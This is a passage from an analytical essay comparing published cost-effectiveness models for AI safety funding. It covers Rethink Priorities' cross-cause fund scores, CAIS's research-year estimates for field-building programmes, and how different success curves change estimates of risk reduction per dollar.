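The weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile, and outcomes above the 99.9th get zero weight. The model then divides by the average weight. The worst outcomes keep their full weight, so a fund that usually achieves nothing, occasionally does great good and less often does great harm can lose nearly all of its estimated benefits but none of its estimated harms.

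This table shows the effect on an invented fund. Benefit and harm are 100 units each, and harm is always half as likely as benefit.

| Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | Risk-neutral score | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 | −1.0 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Rethink Priorities says the scores are negative because the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. The rule can produce a negative score even when the most likely outcome is harmless. In the third row, the fund has no effect 97% of the time and is twice as likely to help as to harm.

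The difficulty of alignment can therefore change whether a fund's score is positive or negative. Someone who comes to think alignment is harder might lower the chance of benefit from 5% to 2%. Even if the chance of harm falls in proportion, the fund goes from slightly worthwhile to harmful under this profile, while a risk-neutral donor would still consider it worthwhile, but less so. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the 97.5% threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results.

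### Large benefits and large harms

The AI fund's two scores together indicate that it does so much worse than the biosecurity fund because its risk-neutral score is the small difference between a very large benefit and an almost equally large harm. The weights average about 0.978, so the outcomes that remain after discounting contribute −2.65 × 10³¹ to the risk-neutral score. That score is 0.11 × 10³¹, so the discounted part of the best outcomes must contribute 2.76 × 10³¹.

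For the biosecurity fund, the same calculation gives a benefit of 1.17 × 10³¹ and a harm of only 0.05 × 10³¹. The AI fund's best outcomes are worth more than twice as much as the biosecurity fund's, but the AI fund scores a tenth as much because the assumed harms cancel about 96% of its benefits. Its low score therefore does not imply that Rethink Priorities thinks AI safety work achieves little.

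This difference is so small that making the AI fund's best outcomes 4% less valuable would reduce its risk-neutral score to zero. Random variation between simulation runs might also change the score's sign, as it did for the long-term averages in the 2023 tool.

The fragility also matters for donors who are unsure which risk profile to use. One method in the model, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across worldviews, weighted by how plausible the donor finds each one. With only these two profiles, the AI fund's average turns negative once the donor gives the sceptical profile more than 4% of the weight, compared with 96% for the biosecurity fund.

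Another profile in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* multiplies every harmful outcome by five. Since the AI fund's harms total at least 2.65 × 10³¹, this would lower the fund's score to about −10³² or below.

One critic of the launch worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The critic argued that the work involves countless judgement calls, and noted that people still hotly debate whether those working on AI risk have done good or harm so far. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, asked critics to name specific inputs they thought were wrong. Good candidates are the probability that the AI fund does harm and the size of that harm, because modest changes to either would determine whether a risk-neutral donor should support the fund.

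### Who drew the diminishing-returns curves

The model allocates a budget $2 million at a time. Each $2 million goes to the funds that the worldviews jointly favour, and each fund's score then falls according to its own diminishing-returns curve. The curve gives a multiplier that starts at 1. At 0.5, another dollar achieves half as much as the first dollar did, and at zero the fund receives nothing more.

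Rethink Priorities based these curves on its own assessments and on advice from outside experts and fund managers. Fund managers can judge how many good grants they could still make, but that differs from knowing how much safety work the world needs. Unlike a difficulty distribution, which includes everyone's work, the AI fund's curve includes only donations to that fund.

The two also operate on very different scales. If the world will spend $10 billion on AI safety before the deadline and success follows Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve, another $200 million would lower the value of the next dollar by only 2%. Rethink Priorities assumes that $200 million is the Cross-Cause Fund's whole budget. If a fund's curve falls steeply over such a sum, something else must be the cause, such as a shortage of good applicants.

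In the March 2026 walkthrough, a risk-neutral donor who counts the far future gives all of a $10 million budget to biosecurity. With $100 million, the donor gives $60 million to biosecurity and $40 million to nuclear policy, alternating between them as each becomes less valuable. The AI fund would receive money only after both had lost about 90% of their initial value. It gets nothing in any of the walkthrough's examples, including those that combine several worldviews.

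Allocating money in small steps has the same weakness as Jones's test of the first dollar. If AI safety work has no effect until it reaches a threshold, the first $2 million scores zero, so a worthwhile programme never starts.

The fund's donations have been far smaller than the budget in the model. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first distribution, in August 2026, came to just over $700,000, less than one step. Rethink Priorities divided it according to the split for $200 million, reasoning that each donor is contributing to one very large donor's portfolio. The split therefore includes funds that become the best choice only after others have received tens of millions of dollars, which makes sense if the larger sum eventually arrives.

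### Fewer successes or more harm

Rethink Priorities admits that its curves don't distinguish between grants that become less likely to succeed as a fund grows and grants that become more likely to backfire. The next table shows why this matters, using an invented grant that does 100 units of good if it succeeds and 100 units of harm if it backfires. In every row after the first, the grant's risk-neutral value is half what it is in the first row.

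| What changes as the fund grows | Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | Risk-neutral value | Value if harm counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 1% | 9 | 5 |
| Both chances halve | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the chance of benefit falls | 5.5% | 1% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the chance of harm rises | 10% | 5.5% | 4.5 | −17.5 |

A multiplier of 0.5 scales the whole score, so it always gives the second row and can never turn a good fund into a harmful one, however much money the fund receives.

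Rising harm is a realistic concern for AI policy work. According to the methodology, several groups may be trying to influence the same governments, one group's mistake can hurt the others' prospects, and this problem is most relevant to AI grantmakers. More funding for the field could create more chances for such mistakes, but the curve would show the resulting harm only as lower effectiveness.

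### How AI progress enters the model

At its launch, the model had a single discount for the effects of AI on other causes. It covered the possibility that an AI catastrophe would cut short the benefits of a malaria or animal welfare programme, or that AI would change the world so much that the programme no longer mattered. The discount lowered the score of every fund, including those for biosecurity and nuclear policy, except the AI fund. The March walkthrough sets it to zero, but the Cross-Cause Fund used 40% in May 2026.

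Davis chose that figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, some of them at AI companies, and then applying his own judgement. He called it an approximation not based on a rigorous model and hoped to replace it with one from a formal survey or expert panel.

A commenter on the launch doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI was advancing so quickly. Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would give AI safety little more and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks. This is surprising, because on the March data a 90% discount would bring the biosecurity fund's risk-neutral score down to almost exactly the AI fund's. Davis explained that the discount doesn't make donors more willing to take long shots. If the AI fund's score is negative under a worldview, making the other funds less effective won't move that worldview's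 money to AI safety.

By November 2026, the methodology had replaced the single discount with a multiplier for each fund. The multiplier is above 1 if AI progress makes the fund's work more effective and below 1 if it makes the work less effective. The model separately accounts for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's benefits short.

In the May version, AI progress had no effect on the AI fund's score. The newer multiplier lets a user represent alignment becoming harder as systems improve, or AI systems speeding up safety research. But the user must estimate the effect outside the model and enter it as one number, which does not vary with how capable AI becomes or how much safety work others have done. If the multiplier scales a fund's score, as the earlier discount did, it also gives perverse results when the score is negative. For example, if a user entered 2 because AI makes safety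 research twice as productive, the sceptical profile's score would fall from −2.71 × 10³¹ to −5.42 × 10³¹.

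## Field-building models that count research years instead of risk

Both of Rethink Priorities' models need an estimate of how much risk a dollar removes. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does safety research and runs training programmes, commissioned models that estimate only how much useful research a course, prize or conference event will add. The modellers accepted that estimating risk reduction would make programmes easier to compare, but they thought it required strong assumptions about how research leads to safety. Evidence about how many people a programme reaches, and what they work on afterwards, is also much easier to collect.

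### The unit

The models count quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Over the 60 years after a programme starts, each participant produces:

QARYs = s × a × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

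Here, s is how much the participant's job counts relative to a scientist's, and a is ability. The modeller calculates this with and without the programme, multiplies the difference by the number of participants, and divides by the cost.

| Factor | Values CAIS uses |
|---|---|
| Type of researcher | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | 1 for professionals, about 0.9 to 1.5 for students |
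| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness 1, trojans 10, power aversion 100, some topics 0 |
| Time discount | Research done a year later is worth 20% less |

Trojans are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and power aversion means training AI systems not to seek power. For undergraduates, the first factor also includes the chances of getting into a PhD programme and then finding a research job.

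*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) starts with a simple example in which a $100,000 programme gives each of 100 researchers a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. That adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million. The example leaves out the time discount. At 20% a year, 60 years of steady work is worth 4.5 years of work today, so the result would fall to about 45 QARYs per $1 million.

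### From $65,000 to 26 research years

The Trojan Detection Challenge offered $50,000 in prizes on a total budget of $65,000. CAIS's figures imply about 200 contestants. If each added 0.6 QARYs, as in the simple example, the contest would produce 120 QARYs. But many contestants were engineers, each counted as a tenth of a scientist, which lowers the total to 45.

CAIS next models the change in research topics. It assumes that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered already spent half their research time on trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average relevance of 5.05. The contest moves 2% of their later research to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. That gain of 0.1 is ten times the gain in the simple example, and the total rises to 360 even though the engineers don't change topics. Time discounting, lower productivity at some ages and people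 leaving AI then reduce it to 26 QARYs, or about 390 per $1 million.

CAIS also modelled a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and estimated its benefit at 150 QARYs, or about 29,000 per $1 million.

| Factors included so far | Challenge, QARYs | Social, QARYs | Social's advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 120 | 180 | 19 times |
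| Type of researcher | 45 | 400 | 112 times |
| Relevance of topics | 360 | 2,100 | 72 times |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time | 26 | 150 | 74 times |

Most of the gap comes from the cost per participant, which was about $300 for the contest and $15 for the social. The rest comes from the professors who attended the social, each of whom counts as much as 100 engineers.

The social's 150 QARYs are about half a QARY per attendee, equivalent to six months of a scientist's work. CAIS counted roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. It estimated the effect on their research by asking people with experience of such programmes, and acknowledged in the 2023 analysis that this "is not a robust method". The contest would overtake the social only if the social changed research topics less than 1/74 as much as CAIS assumed. Even that margin may not be enough, because an evening of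 conversation may change nobody's research, and CAIS had no before-and-after data.

The social is also hard to expand. A workshop at the same conference scores 3,300 QARYs per $1 million on a budget of $110,000, and a hypothetical $35,000 version of the workshop scores 7,000. The extra $75,000 buys only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. The models include diminishing returns only in how many people a budget attracts, and they count the ten-thousandth research year as worth as much as the first.

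### When the difficulty of alignment cancels out

Suppose the chance of success depends on R, the total number of adjusted research years by the time advanced AI arrives. A programme that adds q QARYs per $1 million raises that chance by about q × F′(R). For two programmes, the ratio is:

(q₁ × F′(R)) ÷ (q₂ × F′(R)) = q₁ ÷ q₂

The slope of the success curve cancels out of the comparison between the two events. The social is 74 times as cost-effective as the contest whether an extra research year lowers the risk by one in a million or one in a billion. A funder who accepts CAIS's other inputs can therefore choose between the events without an opinion on how hard alignment is, unless they think the curve is completely flat, in which case neither event is worth anything.

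Counting research years instead of risk works only if the programmes are small compared with the whole field. The models report expected quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), so they treat a guaranteed 10 QARYs and a 1% chance of 1,000 as equal. If the field were known to be 500 research years short of the threshold for solving the problem, the guaranteed 10 would achieve nothing, while the gamble would have a 1% chance of solving it. The 2023 analysis lists ignoring threshold effects among its possible mistakes.

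### When difficulty changes the ranking

The slope doesn't cancel if two programmes produce research at different times. Before the final adjustment, which is mostly time discounting, CAIS's undergraduate research stipends score 18,000 QARYs per $1 million and the Trojan Detection Challenge scores 5,500. Afterwards, the stipends score 340 and the contest 390. At a 20% annual discount rate, a research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because the best safety work needs more advanced models to study, would value a research year today at less than a quarter of one eight years from now.

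The right discount depends partly on the required effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or 15, and that the field will have done 10,000 research years by the earlier date and 40,000 by the later one. Research done now helps in both cases, but research done eight years from now helps only if AGI comes late. Under Dickens's log-normal curve, with a spread of a factor of 3, the later research is worth this much:

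| Median required effort | Value of a research year in eight years, relative to one now |
|---|---|
| 10,000 research years | 10% |
| 40,000 research years | 36% |
| 160,000 research years | 73% |

If alignment is hard, the world will probably fail to solve it if AGI arrives early, whatever anyone does now, so most of the value of research comes from scenarios where AGI arrives late. This makes student programmes look much better. CAIS's discount gives 17% however hard alignment is.

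Difficulty also matters when a kind of research is useful only if alignment is hard. CAIS considered a hypothetical $50,000 prize for work on power aversion. The prize scores 9,900 per $1 million, 25 times as much as the contest on trojans, and nearly all of that advantage comes from its relevance score of 100. Suppose a funder thinks the work has a relevance of 200 if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy. At even odds, the average is CAIS's 100. If the funder gives the hard case only a 5% chance, the average is 10, the same as for trojans, and the advantage almost disappears. Strictly, the funder should also weight each case by the slope of its success curve, since an extra research year may achieve little if alignment is very hard.

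CAIS's modellers note that plausible views about relevance can change a programme's score more than a thousandfold. They treat relevance as a judgement about research topics, but a view about the difficulty of alignment also enters the model through this judgement.

Comparisons with other causes need the slope itself. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, then $1 million saves 200 lives. For the Trojan Detection Challenge to match this, each of its 390 QARYs per $1 million has to save about half a life in expectation. With 8 billion people at stake, that means lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 16 billion. This is a small reduction, but the model doesn't show whether a QARY achieves it. Comparisons within AI safety have the same problem, because the work of lobbyists and politicians doesn't count toward QARYs.

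### What a fixed exchange rate assumes

CAIS's modellers suggest two ways around this limitation. One is to model how QARYs affect later outcomes, such as highly cited papers or even basis points of existential risk. The other is for a funder to set a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, which would at least keep its decisions consistent.

CAIS estimates that paying a talented scientist to work on trojans for a year produces 170 QARYs per $1 million. Denkenberger and colleagues' average inputs give about 7.8 basis points per billion dollars for adding a researcher, not counting anyone that researcher recruits. If those two figures describe the same thing, one QARY lowers the risk by about 1 in 220 million. At that rate, the Trojan Detection Challenge would lower risk by about 18 basis points per billion dollars and the social by about 1,300. The social would then cost around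 $750,000 per basis point, less than a hundredth of the price Linch was comfortable paying. It seems more likely that CAIS overestimated the social than that a conference party reduces risk so cheaply.

A fixed exchange rate is a reasonable approximation for small sums. Applied at every scale, it implies that the probability of success rises linearly with total research. If alignment is solved once research reaches some threshold, this is equivalent to treating every threshold up to some maximum number of research years as equally likely. Funders who use a fixed rate for large budgets are therefore assuming, probably without meaning to, a 90% chance that alignment requires at least a tenth of the maximum they consider possible. Under Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform distribution, the exchange rate would instead halve each time total research doubled.

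CAIS's discount already contains something similar. One reason it gives for the 20% is that a researcher matters more in a field of 3 people than in a field of 300. If the value of a research year is inversely proportional to all the research done so far, and that total grows by 25% a year, then the value of a research year falls by 20% a year. But the discount depends only on the date, so if a donor doubled the size of the field overnight, the next QARY would have the same value in the models as before.

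### Evidence from training programmes

Later evaluations have gone further in measuring how many researchers a programme adds. Holton and Yagudin's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) examines a programme that puts newcomers into small research teams. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp. Of 101 participants in three online camps, 21 published their first AI safety work afterwards, not counting their camp projects. After removing people with earlier research experience in related fields, Holton and Yagudin found 8 who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. They estimate that 5–10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 each.

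In the discussion of the report, this became a QARY estimate. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of research each, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million. Applying CAIS's discount and counting only the half who become scientists lowers this to about 75, and a three-year delay before they start would halve that. The result also depends on who would have joined anyway. In a survey, 4 people called the camp pivotal. If no nonrespondents would have said the same, the conversion rate is 1.6% and the estimate falls from 75 to about 12.

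A comparison group would help to settle this. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published one and only one had published a full cost per outcome. Most applicants are rejected, so Thomas-Walters proposes comparing those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, and checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their data. One organiser objected that a few outstanding participants produce most of the benefit and are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that these participants are also the most likely to have found a job in the field without help.

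Even a good estimate of placements may overstate the research added. As Thomas-Walters points out, a placement adds nothing if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. CAIS's models subtract what participants would have done without the programme, but not what other candidates would have done in the jobs those participants took.

None of these evaluations estimates how the extra research affects risk. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a large research training programme, argued in reply to the audit that nobody can observe reductions in existential risk directly in the near term, and that the available substitute measures may be highly misleading. Kidd's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers still disagree about whether it has made AI safer or more dangerous. If it has made AI more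 dangerous, research years spent on it should count as negative, but the lowest relevance in CAIS's published examples is zero.

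## The same problem put through each function

The published models measure safety effort in dollars, shares of GDP, researchers or research years, and each answers a slightly different question.

| Model | Unit of effort | Function | What stands for difficulty | Required effort | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Any resource, usually dollars | Log-uniform | Lower and upper bounds | Fixed | Every doubling adds the same chance of success |
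| Dickens, 2021 | Dollars | Log-normal | Median and spread | Fixed | Spend at most 3% of capital a year if the AGI median is 2050 |
| Cook and Corlouer | Dollars, turned into preparedness | Logistic | Chance of success today and steepness | Fixed, but research loses 3% a year | Spend 5–35% of capital a year |
| Jones | Share of GDP | Exponential | Removable share and effectiveness | Fixed | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year (zero with consistent units) |
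| Denkenberger and colleagues | Researchers | Logarithmic, from an assumed effect | None | None | The next dollar does 100–400 times more good in resilient foods |
| Shulman and Thornley | Dollars | One assumed total | None | None | A $400 billion package passes a cost-benefit test |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Dollars | Assumed effect, with backfire | None | None | 154 DALYs averted per $1,000 in one default run |
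| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | Dollars given to a fund | Assumed effect, falling as the fund grows | None | None | The AI fund gets nothing in the published examples |
| CAIS | Adjusted research years | Constant returns | None | None | A contest adds 390 research years per $1 million, a social event 29,000 |

Only the first four rows have a curve linking total effort to success. Their results in the last column also depend on different risks, budgets and goals, so comparing those results reveals little about the curves. To compare the curves more fairly, this section applies each one to the same problem.

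### An invented example

Suppose the world has spent $1 billion on alignment, and there is a 20% chance that this is already enough. Nobody will find out whether it is until advanced AI arrives. A donor adds $0.1 billion. How much does this raise the chance of success? In the formulas below, E is total effort in billions of dollars.

With a log-uniform distribution from $0.1 billion to $10,000 billion, the required effort is equally likely to fall in each of five tenfold ranges. The first billion covers one of the five, which gives the 20%. The donor adds:

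ln(1.1) ÷ ln(100,000) = 0.0953 ÷ 11.51 = 0.8 percentage points

An exponential curve has the form F(E) = 1 − e^(−kE). For F(1) to be 20%, k must be −ln(0.8), or 0.223. The donor adds:

0.8 − 0.8^1.1 = 0.8 − 0.782 = 1.8 percentage points

A log-normal curve has the form F(E) = Φ((ln E − ln m) ÷ σ), and Φ equals 20% at −0.842. If σ is 1, the median requirement m must therefore be $2.3 billion, and the donor adds:

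Φ(−0.842 + 0.0953) − 0.2 = 0.228 − 0.2 = 2.8 percentage points

If σ is 2.3, the median is $6.9 billion. The same 10% increase in effort now moves the world a shorter distance along the bell curve:

Φ(−0.842 + 0.0953 ÷ 2.3) − 0.2 = 0.212 − 0.2 = 1.2 percentage points

Someone who knows that the threshold is exactly $5 billion would reject the 20% starting point, because $1 billion is certainly too little, and would conclude that the donor adds nothing.

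The next table extends the same curves to higher levels of effort. Its last two columns give the slope of each curve in percentage points per extra $1 billion.

| Curve | Gain from $0.1 billion, after $1 billion | Success at $10 billion | Slope at $10 billion | Slope at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0.8 points | 40% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Log-normal, σ = 2.3 | 1.2 | 56% | 1.7 | 0.09 |
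| Exponential | 1.8 | 89% | 2.4 | Practically zero |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 2.8 | 93% | 1.4 | 0.0003 |
| Known threshold of $5 billion | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The order changes because each curve spreads the same 100% of probability differently. The narrow log-normal curve puts most of it within a few billion dollars of the starting point, so the donor's money is worth the most there. By $10 billion, only 7% remains. The log-uniform curve puts 60% of its probability on requirements above $10 billion, so the donor's money is worth the least under it at first. At $100 billion, it is tied for the steepest.

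A curve's slope also depends on how fast spending reduces the remaining chance of failure. At $10 billion, the exponential curve has an 11% chance of failure left, and that chance is falling at a rate of 22% per billion dollars, so the slope is 2.4 percentage points per billion. The log-uniform curve has a 60% chance of failure left, but it is falling at only 1.4% per billion.

The constant 22% is a strong assumption, because it means that years of failure would never make the problem look harder. In Wu's model, the chance of success with a sound approach would follow an exponential curve only if the researcher knew how hard the problem was. If the rate of success were equally likely to be high or a tenth as high, the average of the two curves would flatten out much later. When that average is fitted to the same 20%, the donor gains 1.6 points at $1 billion. At $10 billion the slope is 1.7,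 close to that of the wide log-normal curve.

Cook and Corlouer's logistic curve takes preparedness as its input, so spending has to be converted first. In their simplified, research-only version, $1 billion spread evenly over ten years buys 39.8 units of research, and another $0.1 billion buys about 1.2 more. If the chance of success at $1 billion is 20%, the extra $0.1 billion raises it by 0.9 percentage points with the steepness from their hard setting, 1.9 with the medium one and 4.0 with the easy one. At $10 billion, the slopes are 2.7, 1.6 and 0.07 percentage points per additional $1 billion, in the same order. The hard setting now gains the most from extra money instead of the least, because success is already almost certain in the easy one.

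Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, asked what would happen if difficulty followed a log-normal distribution instead of his flat one, but didn't answer the question. In this example, the donor's gain is 1.4 times as large with the wide log-normal curve as with the flat distribution, and 3.4 times as large with the narrow one. Cotton-Barratt expected his modelling assumptions to cause errors of at most a factor of two or three in most cases, which is about right here.

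His formula has a correction factor, θ, for problems that don't fit the box. He warned that θ could be close to zero for a problem that is certain to be hard, such as sending people to other stars. It can also be close to zero for a problem that is almost certainly solved, as the last column of the table shows. At $100 billion, θ is about 0.004 for the narrow log-normal curve.

### The published figures side by side

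Several of the models give a result that converts to basis points per billion dollars.

| Source | Basis points per $1 billion | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer | 375 | The next $0.4 billion of capital after $4 billion, if effort can make a difference |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 18 (range 0.2–100) | One more researcher after $3 billion of spending, including later recruits |
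| Cotton-Barratt | 11 | An illustration with $100 billion of total effort |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | About 0.2 | The default AI megaproject, in one run |
| Shulman and Thornley | 0.025–1 | The AI part of a larger package, depending on how the benefit divides |
| Open Philanthropy | 0.05 | The foundation's last dollar, based on pandemic research |
| Jones | 0.001 | The first billion dollars of national spending |

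The other three models can't be included in the table because Dickens's 2021 essay gives no median requirement, CAIS doesn't link research years to risk, and the scores in Rethink Priorities' 2026 walkthrough combine the risk reduction with the size of the future.

The figures in the table don't all measure the same thing. Cotton-Barratt's 11 basis points are a rise in the chance that somebody solves the problem. If an unsolved problem would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time, that rise reduces catastrophe risk by 1.1 basis points. Shulman and Thornley count any event that kills at least 5 billion people, while Jones counts human extinction.

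### How much the function contributes

The highest figure in the table is about 340,000 times the lowest. Cook and Corlouer look only at worlds where effort matters, and give AGI a 10% chance of going well if it came immediately. That leaves 9,000 basis points of risk for safety work to remove, compared with 50 in Jones's baseline. This difference accounts for a factor of 180 of the gap and doesn't depend on the shape of either curve.

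A difference of a factor of about 1,900 remains, much of it due to how much safety costs in each model. In Jones's baseline, removing half of the removable risk costs a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, while in Cook and Corlouer's model the community reaches a 32% discounted chance of success with $4 billion.

Swapping the two functions shows how much of the gap could come from their shapes. In Cook and Corlouer's results, a funder with almost no money still has a 3.1% discounted chance of success, partly because of research the community has already done. An exponential curve that starts at 3.1% and passes through their 31.7% at $4 billion has a slope at that point of 530–600 basis points per billion, depending on the maximum discounted chance. Their own figure is 375, so the swap multiplies the result by about 1.5.

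The same exercise has a far larger effect on Jones's model. Suppose that total spending is $10 billion, and that $31 trillion still has an even chance of being enough in the cases where prevention is possible. The next billion dollars then removes:

- 0.0011 basis points with Jones's exponential curve
- 0.0019 with a log-normal curve and σ = 2.3
- 0.24 with a log-uniform curve that starts at $1 billion

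The last figure is over 200 times the first, although the risk, the removable share and the median requirement are identical. Cook and Corlouer's inputs describe the chance of success at roughly the level of effort the community has reached. Jones's describe the effect of a sum 3,000 times larger than total spending, so the function determines the estimated effect of any smaller sum. A modeller who starts from a judgement about a vast programme therefore has to choose the curve more carefully than one who starts from a judgement about current effort.

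Under logarithmic returns, a tenfold error in forecasting other people's spending makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten. That error is larger than the gap between any two smooth curves at $1 billion of effort in the invented example.

The models usually multiply by the baseline risk, so raising it from 1% to 10% makes the estimate ten times larger. The definition of success can affect the estimate as much, as the conversion of Cotton-Barratt's 11 basis points shows.

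Backfire has a smaller effect on most of the published averages. In Rethink Priorities' hypothetical projects, lowering the chance that an effect is good from 90% to 55% halves the expected risk reduction, from 1.6 to 0.8 basis points per billion. But unlike a change of curve, backfire can turn a positive estimate negative.

### Sensitivity tests that leave the curve alone

None of the eight models or groups appears to have a published sensitivity analysis that replaces its success curve with a different one. Most of the tests change the numbers inside a single function.

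Jones reports twelve sets of inputs, in which the best budget ranges from 5.9% to 29.5% of GDP. Bringing the danger forward from ten years to five raises the budget from 15.8% to 16.9%, and halving the value of a life lowers it to 8.3%. Every case and every simulation uses the exponential curve. The results look robust partly because none of the tests varies the assumption that returns diminish very slowly.

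Jones's paper also contains a second function, a rough rule that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its level. If this rule held at $10 billion of total spending, another $1 billion would remove at least 0.1 basis points of a 1% risk, about 90 times as much as in the full model. Jones compares the two functions only at the full model's recommended budgets, where 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.06–0.7%. The rough rule looks cautious at those budgets, but it is much more optimistic than the full model at anything like current spending.

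Cook and Corlouer go further by changing how money turns into research. In their standard case, the cost of new research doesn't depend on how much already exists. They also try a case where existing research allows more work to be done in parallel, and one where progress increasingly depends on a few hard problems that few people can solve. In both, the best plan is to spend faster than in the standard case. They found the second result surprising and left it for later work. They also suggest letting research become more or less parallel as the field advances, which the published model can't do.

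Their alternate model also assumes that success follows an S-shaped curve, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the S shape is right. The easy, medium and hard settings assume a 50%, 25% and 10% chance of success, respectively, after a year in which the community uses half of its stock of skills, people and trust.

Dickens changed what his fund was trying to maximise but kept the log-normal curve. Cotton-Barratt compared his box with a Pareto distribution, but this is a weak test because the two functions give nearly the same returns.

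Rethink Priorities calculates each fund's effects under eight risk profiles. In one of its published examples, the allocation depends heavily on the rule for combining two views. A donor with $10 million gives 80% weight to a view that discounts the best outcomes and 20% to a risk-neutral one. If each view controls its own share of the money, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity, but if the model averages the views' scores, biosecurity gets all $10 million. The model applies both rules after estimating how a dollar affects extinction risk, so neither rule tests that estimate. Rethink Priorities is working on a more advanced sensitivity analysis that will vary the distributions of the inputs.

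### Conclusions that survive a change of function

Comparisons between small, similar projects are the most reliable because the slope of the curve cancels out, as it did for CAIS's contest and social event.

The advice to spend AI safety money faster when AGI is near also holds with Dickens's log-normal curve and with all three of Cook and Corlouer's logistic settings when the median date moves from 2050 to 2030. The recommended spending rates never exceed 5% a year in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the forum version of Dickens's 2021 essay, but reach 35% in Cook and Corlouer's model. Part of this gap arises because the two models treat leftover money differently.

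Being somewhat wrong about the rate may not matter much. According to Cook and Corlouer, the best schedule is generally only 5–15% better than spending each year's investment return and keeping the capital constant.

The timing advice does not extend to charitable giving in general. Rethink Priorities suggests that donors give at least 2–8% throughout the period before transformative AI, and more now if they think it is unlikely within a decade. It also recommends raising donations if AGI does not arrive, whereas Dickens's fund spends more slowly once the median date has passed. Its advice is for donors who may support any cause and who expect their money to remain useful after transformative AI, but it tells those concerned about AI safety to give more now.

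Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early AI holds in the invented example. Suppose total effort will be $1 billion if AI comes soon and $10 billion if it comes later. The log-uniform curve is ten times steeper at $1 billion than at $10 billion, and the other smooth curves in the table are between 7 and 20 times steeper. Combined with the researchers' median estimates for the other two ratios, these differences make work on early scenarios 2.3 to 6.7 times as valuable as work on later ones.

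The conclusion reverses if the required effort is very probably out of reach by the early date. With a median required effort of $100 billion and σ = 1, an extra dollar raises the chance of success almost 300 times as much in the later scenario as in the early one. A funder therefore needs some view on difficulty, at least on whether early success is plausible.

For a risk-neutral donor, changing the curve affects comparisons with malaria nets only if the donor ignores the far future. Duffy estimated that, counting only the next 150 years, a project would have to reduce risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to be ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. A threefold change in either direction would leave Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate of 18 above that threshold and the 2023 megaproject's 0.2 below it. The same change could raise the top of the range for Shulman and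 Thornley's AI measures, which is 1, above the threshold.

None of the three curves supports Jones's recommendation to spend at least 1% of GDP. With consistent units and his baseline inputs, the exponential curve gives a best budget of zero. The log-uniform curve described above gives about $820 billion over ten years, or 0.27% of GDP a year, if each basis point is worth $340 billion in American lives. The log-normal curve gives about $910 billion. On that curve, the first billion dollars returns much less than it costs, so Jones's first-dollar test would wrongly reject the whole programme.

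Changing the function can also reverse a decision about a much smaller programme. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety breaks even at 0.015 basis points per billion dollars. Jones's baseline falls far short of that rate with his exponential curve, but is more than ten times the rate with the log-uniform curve and $10 billion already spent.

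## What changes if required effort rises with AI capability

The comparisons so far, like most models that include required effort, hold it fixed while AI improves. This is reasonable if D means the work needed to make one particular system safe, such as the first AGI, because the definition then fixes that system's capability. It is doubtful if developers then build stronger systems that must each be safe too.

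Three of the models make some allowance for change. Cotton-Barratt treats work done long before AI arrives as less relevant than work done just before. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model includes a multiplier for AI progress, which users must estimate outside the model. Cook and Corlouer come closest to modeling a rise in required effort, since they suggest using depreciation to represent research that becomes outdated as capabilities advance.

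### Shrinking research and growing requirements

Because research in Cook and Corlouer's model loses 3% of its value a year, a funder who wants to hold a stock of R units steady must spend this much each year, in millions of dollars:

x = (0.03 × R)^(1 ÷ 0.3) = (0.03 × R)^3.3

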